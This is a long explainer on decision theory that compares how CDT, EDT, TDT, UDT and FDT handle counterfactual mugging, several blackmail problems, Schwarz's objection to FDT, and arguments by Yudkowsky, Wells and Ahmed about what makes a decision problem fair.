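You might want to pay the driver but refuse Omega. If both predictors are perfect, you can do this by following a simple rule of rejecting the act that looks best now only when doing so is part of a policy that leaves you better off however the coin lands. A fallible driver complicates the rule, because a payer she misjudges dies where a refuser would have survived. Even so, everyone who pays her in the city has already received the ride.

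*Two Types of Updatelessness* confirms that a theory can handle all-upside cases without handling mixed-upside ones, and gives asymptotic decision theory as an example. Simple policy selection, by contrast, handles both in the same way. Similarly, in 2009 Yudkowsky thought that TDT dealt with Parfit's hitchhiker, but he had no general theory that recommended paying in counterfactual mugging.

A commenter objected that such a theory isn't reflectively consistent, so an AI that started with it wouldn't keep it for long. The reply was that full updatelessness may be impossible to combine with uncertainty about mathematics, because with logical coins no clear rule determines how much an agent should calculate before it fixes its policy. All-upside choices are safer because they remain good when the agent's probabilities change.

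Full updatelessness can also be expensive. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes a case in which you pay Omega and it returns a week later with the same request about the same coin toss. The prior probability of heads is still one half, so the argument for paying is as strong as before. If each visit has a separate prize, ten visits have a prior expected value of $49,500. But once the coin has landed tails, you pay $1,000 over those visits and get nothing, whereas a hitchhiker who pays ten fares gets ten rides.

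You can consistently follow a rule of accepting only cases with no downside, but you would want to abandon it before any mugging you could foresee.

### Blackmail

Now suppose that a blackmailer demands $100 and will cause you to lose $10,000 if you refuse. She threatens only people she predicts will pay. The prior values are:

- Pay: −$100 × *p*
- Refuse: −$10,000 × (1 − *p*)

Refusing is the better policy when $10,100 × *p* exceeds $10,000, which means *p* must be above about 0.990.

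| Blackmailer's accuracy | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −$90 | −$1,000 |
| 0.99 | −$99 | −$100 |
| 0.995 | −$99.50 | −$50 |
| 0.999 | −$99.90 | −$10 |

Once the threat has arrived, you lose $100 if you pay and $10,000 if you refuse, so paying is the better act. Being a refuser helps only by making the threat less likely to arrive. The blackmailer must be very accurate for refusing to be the better policy, because a misjudged refuser loses a hundred times as much as a payer. With a demand of *D* and a loss of *L*, refusing is the better policy when her accuracy *p* > *L* / (*L* + *D*). If she demanded $9,000 instead of $100, the threshold would fall to about 0.526.

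In Soares and Fallenstein's counterfactual blackmail, an artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. An honest researcher obtains its source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. He has written a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the agent at least $150 million each. Once deployed, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the agent can stop it only by sending him $100 million. He is afraid of losing his own money, so he deploys the virus only if he is quite sure the agent will pay.

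A CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can see this in the code, so he deploys the virus. An agent that would refuse never faces the threat and loses nothing. If the researcher were sometimes wrong, but equally accurate about payers and refusers, and the loss were exactly $150 million, refusing would still be the better policy at any accuracy above 0.6.

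The virus also removes a possible reason to refuse. An ordinary blackmailer might not carry out a threat that would hurt him too, but the researcher can't call off the virus.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar case, *mechanical blackmail*, in which a computer program will publish information that would cost the agent $1,000,000 unless the agent pays $1,000. CDT and EDT agents pay, while an FDT agent generally refuses. Such an agent supposes that its procedure outputs "refuse" and concludes that the blackmailer would probably never have run the program.

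But FDT doesn't always refuse. In a version with an imperfect blackmailer, payers always receive the threat and refusers receive it only by mistake. If she makes this mistake 0.09% of the time, a refuser loses $900 on average, which is less than $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses even when it is holding the letter and knows that she has misjudged it. If the error rate is above 0.1%, the agent pays. (The paper says that the agent would pay at an error rate of 0.011%, but a refuser would then lose only $110 on average. The intended figure was probably 0.11%.)

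#### An old copy of the code

In *retro blackmail*, Soares and Fallenstein change the timing of their story. The researcher now has the agent's original source code, and the agent gets a chance to rewrite itself before he decides whether to deploy the virus. He knows about this chance and has to predict how the agent will use it.

A CDT agent declines to rewrite itself to refuse payment because it reasons that its decision has no effect on the copy the researcher is studying. If he expects it to pay, he will deploy the virus anyway, and being unable to pay would then cost it another $50 million. If it is certain that the copy would decline the rewrite, it will pay up to $49 million to avoid being rewritten. An agent that treats the two decisions as outputs of the same algorithm reasons that the copy will choose as it does, so it rewrites itself and never receives the threat.

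An updateless version of CDT refuses to pay in counterfactual blackmail but still pays in retro blackmail. Choosing a policy before observing the threat isn't enough to make the agent refuse if it believes its policy has no connection with the forecast.

### XOR blackmail

The blackmailer in the cases above can cause the loss, but in XOR blackmail she only sends a letter about a loss she plays no part in causing. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two statements is true.

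You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether you would send her $1,000 if she wrote to you. She sends a letter explaining the arrangement if exactly one of these statements is true:

- You don't have termites, and you will pay when you receive the letter.
- You have termites, and you will refuse when you receive the letter.

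With a perfect predictor, the results are:

| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | Letter arrives; you lose $1,000 | No letter; you lose $1,000,000 |
| Policy of refusing | No letter; you lose nothing | Letter arrives; you lose $1,000,000 |

Your policy affects whether you get a letter but not whether you have termites. Refusing saves $1,000 if there are no termites and makes no difference if there are. Refusing is therefore the better policy unless termites are certain.

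Soares and Fallenstein's original version, *evidential blackmail*, has much higher stakes. Their stock-trading agent assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the researcher asks for $100 million. On average, a policy of paying loses 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million, while a policy of refusing loses $0.6 million.

A CDT agent refuses to pay because paying can't remove termites. An EDT agent pays because, given that the letter has arrived, paying would show that the house is free of termites and refusing would show that it is infested. It therefore compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000. Anyone who can predict an EDT agent can reliably take its money by sending it good news.

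A standard defence of EDT, due to Ellery Eells, is that an agent with enough self-knowledge already knows what its choice would reveal. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this doesn't help here, because even if the agent knows it will pay, the letter still connects refusing with termites.

EDT makes the same choice if the predictor is only 99% accurate. Suppose the chance of termites is 1%. After receiving the letter, the agent's probability of termites is about 0.01% if it pays and 50% if it refuses. Its expected loss is about $1,100 if it pays and $500,000 if it refuses, so it pays. Before the letter arrives, however, a policy of refusing is no evidence of termites and saves about $980 on average, so an EDT agent that chose its policy then would refuse.

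FDT and CDT both refuse to pay, but for different reasons. Suppose that you have termites, receive the letter and refuse. According to CDT, if you had paid, the letter would still have come and you would have lost another $1,000, so the perfect predictor would have made a mistake. According to FDT, the predictor would have predicted that you would pay and sent no letter. Under both theories, the house would still have had termites.

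| | Better policy | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payer-only mugging | Pay if *p* > 0.5025 | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, $1,000 fare | Pay if *p* > 0.50025 | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Payer-only blackmail, $100 demand and $10,000 loss | Refuse if *p* > 0.990 | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse at any accuracy | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |

The verdicts for FDT assume an accuracy above the threshold, and those for EDT in XOR blackmail assume a reliable predictor.

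### Schwarz's objection

Schwarz thinks FDT's recommendation about blackmail is absurd. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet if you pay her $1 once. Schwarz says of course you should pay. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to receive such threats. Schwarz objects that you have already received one, so not being blackmailed is no longer an option.

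He adds two conditions. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so an FDT agent could still receive the threat. You are also certain you will never be in a similar situation again, so your refusal can't discourage future blackmailers.

His first condition matters because the blackmailer threatens only people she predicts will pay, so every refuser who receives a threat is someone she misjudged. He suffers the loss, while the refusers she judged correctly are never threatened. Refusing would be all-upside if she predicted perfectly, but it is mixed-upside if she can make mistakes. A hitchhiker who pays in the city, by contrast, is alive because the driver judged him correctly. You could therefore agree with FDT about the driver and with Schwarz about the blackmailer.

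#### Replies from defenders of FDT

A commenter on Schwarz's blog argued in 2019 that an FDT agent can't receive a threat from a perfect blackmailer, so it can't end up in the situation where it does badly. If the blackmailer is fallible, the commenter argued, such situations are rare enough for FDT to do better overall. Schwarz answered that he had always meant the fallible case. He accepted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he thought a decision theory should be judged by how well agents do in the problems they actually face, however they came to face them. By that test, someone who has received the threat does much better by paying.

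A LessWrong user called dxu gave another reply, which a reader brought to Schwarz's attention in 2020. dxu argued that the story doesn't specify whether you are the real person or only a hypothetical version of yourself, and that your decision determines which you are. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. Soares and Fallenstein make a similar but more cautious claim, that an updateless agent acts *as if* it can't tell whether it is seeing the virus or is only part of the researcher's prediction. This describes the agent's behaviour accurately, but someone who can tell the difference still needs a reason to act as if he couldn't.

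In 2022, a commenter called James correctly objected that FDT would pay if the demand were small enough given the blackmailer's accuracy. With a $1 demand and a $100,000 loss, refusing is the better policy only if she misjudges fewer than about one person in 100,000. Few real blackmailers could be that accurate, so in practice FDT would usually recommend paying, as Schwarz does. Schwarz conceded that FDT might pay, but asked whether it would still refuse a sufficiently reliable blackmailer who wanted $1. It would, so the objection only limits the disagreement to extremely accurate predictors.

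The forum post *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"* rejects several of Schwarz's criticisms as unfair or wrong. A commenter there says a trivial calculation shows that winning agents don't give in to blackmail. But that calculation measures how well a policy does overall, and Schwarz asks whether overall performance should guide someone who has already received a threat. He admits that neither side can prove its answer from premises the other accepts.

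#### What FDT compares

Schwarz also questions whether FDT evaluates the act of refusing. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a journal article on the theory, explains that when an FDT agent imagines a different output, it imagines every instance of its algorithm producing that output. If the algorithm outputs "refuse" and the blackmailer predicts perfectly, she sends no threat, so the agent never gets to refuse. FDT therefore judges refusing entirely by a situation in which the agent doesn't refuse.

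In ordinary English, if you were to refuse, then you would refuse. Schwarz concludes that FDT can't be a theory of what would happen if you performed each act, and that its defenders should say they are evaluating the supposition that FDT recommends refusing. This would make the theory clearer. It would also make the disagreement easier to see, because a person who has received the threat can choose whether to pay but not whether the threat arrived.

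#### Pride instead of a new decision theory

Schwarz thinks an agent can get most of the benefits of refusing blackmail without FDT. Someone who would rather be ruined than submit will refuse even under CDT, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. To design a successful agent for a world like ours, Schwarz would give it CDT and make it care about what happens to others.

James objected that this changes the agent's goals instead of finding a better strategy for the goals it has. Changing the goals would also remove the standard for comparing decision theories, since you could excuse almost any bad recommendation by giving the agent different preferences.

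Pride also makes people refuse in cases where FDT recommends paying. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to paying will refuse even a blackmailer who threatens everybody, regardless of what she predicts they will do. Refusing her doesn't make the threat less likely, so a person without such pride who follows FDT would pay.

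## Predictors that respond to the algorithm and not to its choices

The researcher in counterfactual blackmail reads an agent's source code to find out whether the agent would pay. He could also read it to find out which decision theory the agent uses, and reward or punish the agent for that alone. His behaviour depends on the agent's algorithm in both cases, but if he cares only about whether the agent would pay, he will treat two agents alike whenever they would make the same choice.

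The forum post *Problematic Problems for TDT* includes an openly hostile case called "Discrimination". Omega offers Newcomb's two boxes, but it leaves the opaque one empty if it detects that you run TDT and puts $1,000,000 in it otherwise. Your choice doesn't affect the contents, so you should take both boxes whatever theory you use. TDT agents get $1,000 and everyone else gets $1,001,000.

### What makes a problem fair

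A decision problem is *fair* if an agent's chance of each payoff depends only on the choices it would make in the situations the problem describes, and not on how it reasons.

*Timeless Decision Theory* by Yudkowsky contains a similar idea. It calls a problem *decision-determined* if the mechanism that works out what each agent receives uses nothing about the agent except its choices. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined because the mechanism uses your choice, both when Omega fills the box and when you take your winnings, but not your age, your genes or your decision theory.

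A record of people's choices and outcomes can't show that a problem is decision-determined. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines. Everyone who chose vaccine A was ill for a week, and everyone who chose B was ill for a month. But B would make people with a certain gene ill for only a day, and by coincidence none of them has tried it. Someone who knows she has the gene should choose B despite the record.

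Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem fails the test too. His predictor penalizes people who choose at random, even if they end up taking one box. Yudkowsky therefore assumes that the predictor is equally reliable whatever method you use to choose. Calculations that use a single accuracy *p* for all payers or all refusers make the same assumption.

In a decision-determined problem, every agent faces the same table of choices and payoffs. An agent that knows the table can pick the choice with the highest expected payoff, and no other agent can systematically do better. Yudkowsky calls this agent Gloria. CDT does as well as Gloria on *action-determined* problems, a narrower class in which payoffs depend only on acts the agent has already performed. Newcomb's problem isn't action-determined, because Omega fills the box before you act.

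Yudkowsky and Soares later informally defined a problem as fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". They said they had found no intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

The two definitions differ on choices that an agent never has to make. Yudkowsky's earlier definition lets the mechanism refer only to decisions that the agent definitely faces at some point. Read literally, this excludes counterfactual mugging, because when the coin lands heads, Omega rewards you for an answer you never have to give. The later definition drops this restriction, and the paper then uses mechanical blackmail to illustrate FDT's success, although agents that would refuse a perfect blackmailer never receive the threat.

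### Penalties for using a particular theory

A predictor could pay $1,000,000 to everyone except the users of one theory. You can write such a rule against any theory, including the best one, so the result isn't evidence of how well the theory's users choose. Rules that favor one theory's users have the same problem. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could make its followers rich by paying only them.

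An agent can still choose well or badly in an unfair problem. One reader of *Problematic Problems for TDT* imagined a version of Newcomb's problem that gives any CDT agent an extra billion dollars. A TDT agent can't get that bonus, but it should still leave with $1,000,000 instead of $1,000.

Another forum example penalizes an agent without inspecting its code. Suppose a program called BestDecisionAgent does at least as well as any other on every fair problem. Omega simulates you in a separate test of rationality, then lets you choose between $1 and a payment that depends on what you did in the test. The payment is $100 if you behaved differently from BestDecisionAgent and $2 if you behaved the same way. BestDecisionAgent collects $2, while an agent that did something foolish in the test can collect $100. The writer argued that this problem was as fair as Newcomb's and that there could therefore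 be no best decision theory.

A reader replied that the payoff should depend only on what the agent does in the problem at hand, whereas Omega's offer depends on an unrelated test. That seems right. Another reader pointed out that the winner has to fail somewhere else to get its $100. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common such an Omega is, just as the value of a policy of paying depends on how common No-mega is.

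### A box filled by a simulated TDT agent

*Problematic Problems for TDT* also describes a less obvious penalty. Omega tells you that before you came in, it simulated a TDT agent facing this problem. Omega put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took one box and nothing if it took both. The transparent box holds $1,000, as usual.

A TDT agent treats the simulated agent's choice as linked to its own, as it would in Newcomb's problem, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT or EDT agent can follow this reasoning, conclude that the opaque box is full, and take both boxes for $1,001,000. If the transparent box held almost a million dollars, either agent would leave with nearly twice as much as the TDT agent.

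The problem looks fair because Omega doesn't examine you at all. It fills the boxes in the same way for everyone, and you keep what you take. But on TDT's way of working out what would follow from each choice, the payoffs are:

| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| TDT agent | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Any other agent | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

On this reading, the problem is unfair because the payoff for taking both boxes depends on which algorithm the agent runs. One reader explained that every agent except a TDT agent knows it isn't the simulated one. A TDT agent lacks this information because of the algorithm it runs, not because of anything it decides.

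A causal decision theorist would reject the table. The opaque box is in fact full, so a TDT agent that took both boxes would also get $1,001,000. Whether the problem is fair therefore depends on what would happen if a TDT agent chose differently, which is what the theories disagree about.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar difficulty. Someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does, so the FDT agent always loses, while other agents may win. They suggest comparing the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent in a game against a copy of a CDT agent. But they know of no general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into an equivalent one that is unfair to another.

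#### Can a TDT agent tell itself apart from the simulation?

Some readers tried to defend TDT by making each agent distinguishable from the others. Suppose two TDT programs are identical except for a comment in the code that names one Alice and the other Bob. Omega simulates Alice and shows both programs the code it simulated. Alice can't tell whether she is the simulation, so she takes one box. Bob sees that the code isn't his, so he takes both.

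One worry was that programs this sensitive to small differences would stop cooperating with each other in a prisoner's dilemma. A defender replied that Alice and Bob can treat their choices as linked in the prisoner's dilemma because each faces a near-copy in the same position. In the box problem, their positions differ because the simulated Alice faces a simulation of Alice, while Bob faces a simulation of someone else.

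This helps Bob, but Omega could simulate Bob instead. Omega could also keep the code secret and say only how it chose which agent to simulate. Then neither program could rule out being the simulation.

#### A coin toss between two simulations

In another variant, Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, so neither theory is singled out. The TDT agent takes one box and finds the million half the time, for an average of $500,000. The CDT agent takes both boxes and averages $501,000. (The comment that describes this variant gives $500,500, apparently by mistake.)

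The TDT agent wouldn't gain by imitating its rival. If both kinds of agent took both boxes, both simulations would too, and everyone would get $1,000. A reader pointed out that the CDT agents are the ones making an expensive mistake. If they took one box, both simulations would take one box and they would get $1,000,000. They end up slightly richer than TDT agents only because their choice costs both groups money, while they also collect the extra $1,000.

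#### The least likely box

The post's other main example has ten boxes, one of which contains $1,000,000, and you may take only one box. Omega has simulated a TDT agent many times and put the money in the box that the agent was least likely to take, using the lowest-numbered box if there was a tie. The TDT agent does best by choosing among all ten at random, which gives it a 10% chance. This makes all ten boxes tie, so Omega puts the money in box 1, and any other agent can work this out and collect it.

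A reader observed that the same game could be set up with any other theory in place of TDT. Another compared the result to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Adding one of these statements as an axiom gives a new system with unprovable truths of its own. Likewise, if you revise TDT to do well in this game, Omega can simulate the revised theory instead. One reader concluded that such problems can't be used to rank decision theories unless a version aimed at a particular theory is especially likely to occur. That conclusion is sensible, since every theory has a version in which it does badly.

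The game becomes fair if Omega instead simulates *you*, whatever theory you use, and puts $100 in whichever of two boxes the simulation didn't choose. It is then equally hard for everyone. If Omega can't foresee random choices, you can toss a coin and win $50 on average, and a comment under the follow-up post *Sneaky Strategies for TDT* notes that nobody else can do better.

### Which of the earlier problems are fair?

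Most of the problems with predictors are fair if you count choices that an agent would make in situations it never reaches.

| Problem | What the payoffs depend on, besides chance | Fair? | Who may never face the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, with equal accuracy for every method | Which boxes you would take | Yes | Nobody |
| Counterfactual mugging | Whether you would pay on tails | Yes | Anyone whose coin lands heads |
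| Extremely counterfactual mugging | Whether you would pay if asked | Yes | People predicted to pay |
| Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | What you would take on seeing a full or an empty box | Yes | Everyone sees only one of the two |
| Payer-only mugging and blackmail | Whether you would pay if asked | Yes | People predicted to refuse |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Whether you would pay in the city | Only if the driver responds to nothing else | People the driver leaves behind |
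| Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem | Which boxes you would take, and whether you choose at random | No | Nobody |
| Discrimination | Which boxes you take, and whether you run TDT | No | Nobody |

The hitchhiker's case is less clear because a real driver's decision can depend on more than what the hitchhiker would do. Yudkowsky notes that some people may blush more easily because of how they reason, and that others sincerely but wrongly believe they will pay. He still thinks the case counts against CDT, because CDT miscalculates if the driver's decision depends even slightly on what the hitchhiker would do.

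In a fair problem, you can compare policies without asking which theory produced them. In counterfactual mugging, Omega rewards anyone who would pay on tails, including someone who would pay out of superstition. So this Omega doesn't favour UDT the way the hostile Omega disfavours TDT.

### Did payers and refusers have the same opportunities?

Causal decision theorists have a different complaint about fairness. Even if Omega responds only to choices, one-boxers usually find a full box and two-boxers usually find an empty one. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), says that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He calls one-boxers *pre-rewarded*, since the predictor put the money in place before they chose.

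*Timeless Decision Theory* quotes a passage by the philosopher James Joyce about Rachel, who takes both boxes, and Irene, who takes one. Rachel can admit that she wishes she were more like Irene, because she wants Irene's full box. But she still thinks that anyone in front of the boxes should take the extra thousand, whether or not the million is there. Yudkowsky replies that Rachel's wish concerns only what she would choose. She doesn't need Irene's genes or Irene's theory, because anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million.

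*Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (Wells, 2019) compares Newcomb's problem with a case called Bluecomb, in which an observer fills the opaque box if you appear to have blue eyes. Suppose blue-eyed people happen to take one box and green-eyed people take both. The blue-eyed people end up much richer, although they foolishly leave $1,000 behind every time.

Wells holds that wealth is evidence of good choices only if everyone had the same opportunities when they chose. His example is a box that contains either a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, depending on a fair coin flip. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. People who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, and people who pay lose $2,000 on average. Both groups face the same odds, so the difference in wealth shows that paying is a mistake.

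One objection to the comparison with eye colour is that your eyes stay blue when you take both boxes, so the observer's decision doesn't depend on your choice. Wells makes Newcomb's problem look more like Bluecomb by supposing that the predictor scans your brain for a property that one-boxers tend to have. If someone with that property would find the million even when taking both boxes, the predictor is responding to the property and not the choice, so the problem is no longer decision-determined. A predictor that runs a copy of your reasoning does respond to the choice.

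But Wells's main point doesn't depend on the scan, because the boxes' contents are settled before you choose, however Omega makes its prediction. Defenders of FDT would answer that you still have an opportunity to be predicted as a one-boxer, and that a two-boxer fails to take it.

#### When a coin decides whom Omega asks

Counterfactual mugging also uses a fair coin, but it doesn't meet Wells's condition. The coin gives payers and refusers the same chance of being asked for $100, but on heads, Omega's prediction decides who receives the $10,000. If Omega gave the money to everyone whose coin landed heads, payers would average $4,950 and refusers $5,000. Payers are richer in the original problem only because Omega withholds the money from refusers.

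On tails, payers and refusers have equal opportunities, and refusers end up $100 better off. By Wells's standard, the only fair comparison between them therefore favours refusing.

The complaint is easier to make when the offer depends on a prediction. Someone who would refuse to pay the driver usually doesn't reach the city, so he doesn't get to make the choice he is judged on. In extremely counterfactual mugging, an accurate Omega asks nearly all the refusers for money and gives nearly all the payers $1,000 without asking them to pay.

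But the complaint isn't much stronger in these cases than in counterfactual mugging. In counterfactual mugging too, refusers do better than payers among the people Omega asks. The coin makes payers and refusers equally likely to face the choice, but payers are still richer on average because of a prediction. To use that wealth as an argument for paying, you have to accept that you are responsible for the prediction.

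The two standards of fairness can give opposite results. Newcomb's problem is fair by Yudkowsky's standard, but Wells thinks one-boxers have better opportunities in it. When a simulated TDT agent determines the contents of the box, the same $1,001,000 is there for every visitor. By Wells's standard, the visitors have equal opportunities and the TDT agent leaves $1,000 behind, but according to TDT, the agent never had the opportunity to take both sums.

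### Could followers of EDT be the poorer ones?

Lewis considered whether a predictor could put one-boxers at a disadvantage by announcing that it will leave the million only for people who make the choice EDT counts as irrational. He showed that this is impossible. If the irrational choice were to take one box, the million would go to one-boxers, and EDT would then recommend taking one box. The same contradiction arises for taking both. If EDT ranked the choices equally, nobody would get a million, and taking both would be better by $1,000.

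Lewis reluctantly concluded that the dispute over Newcomb's problem was a standoff, because two-boxers can consistently say that the predictor rewards irrationality and one-boxers can consistently deny it. Similarly, a theory that chooses policies by their prior value recommends any policy that the agent knows beforehand brings a large enough reward. A predictor can still make the theory's followers poor, but only by penalizing them for something other than their choices.

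Wells claims to have found a problem in which EDT agents have the same opportunities as CDT agents but end up poorer. He starts with the box that contains a check or an invoice and adds a predictor, which forecasts whether you will buy the box and then sets a light:

- **Check, and you are expected to take the box for free:** the light is on.
- **Invoice, and you are expected to buy the box:** the light is off.
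- **Either of the other combinations:** a fair coin decides.

You can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it. Suppose the predictor is perfect and an EDT agent sees that the light is on. Buying the box would show that it contains the check, for a certain gain of $3,000. Taking it for free would leave a one-third chance of the invoice, for an expected gain of about $2,667, so the agent buys the box. If the light is off, the agent also buys the box, because buying has an expected loss of about $3,667 and taking it for free has a certain loss of $4,000.

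An EDT agent that foresees this pays $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever it sees, and gains $1,000 on average.

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, disputes the example. He argues that it can be turned into four different decision problems, and that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each of them. He also claims that in another case both groups have the same opportunities and CDT agents end up poorer.

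In a separate paper, *Frankfurt Cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed argues against the claim that two-boxers never had an opportunity to get more than a thousand dollars. In a Frankfurt case, a person acts on his own initiative, but something would have forced him to act the same way if he had been about to do otherwise. Philosophers often say this person had no opportunity to act differently. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this can't also defend two-boxers by saying they had no opportunity to get more. A causal decision theorist could respond by rejecting the usual description of Frankfurt cases.

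Even if Wells is right about EDT, his example doesn't count against choosing a policy beforehand. The coin determines what is in the box, and buying the box always costs $3,000, so the best policy is to look at the light for free and never buy. An updateless EDT agent would follow this policy and gain $1,000 on average, the same as a CDT agent. The ordinary EDT agent pays to avoid seeing the light because it knows that it would update on what it saw.
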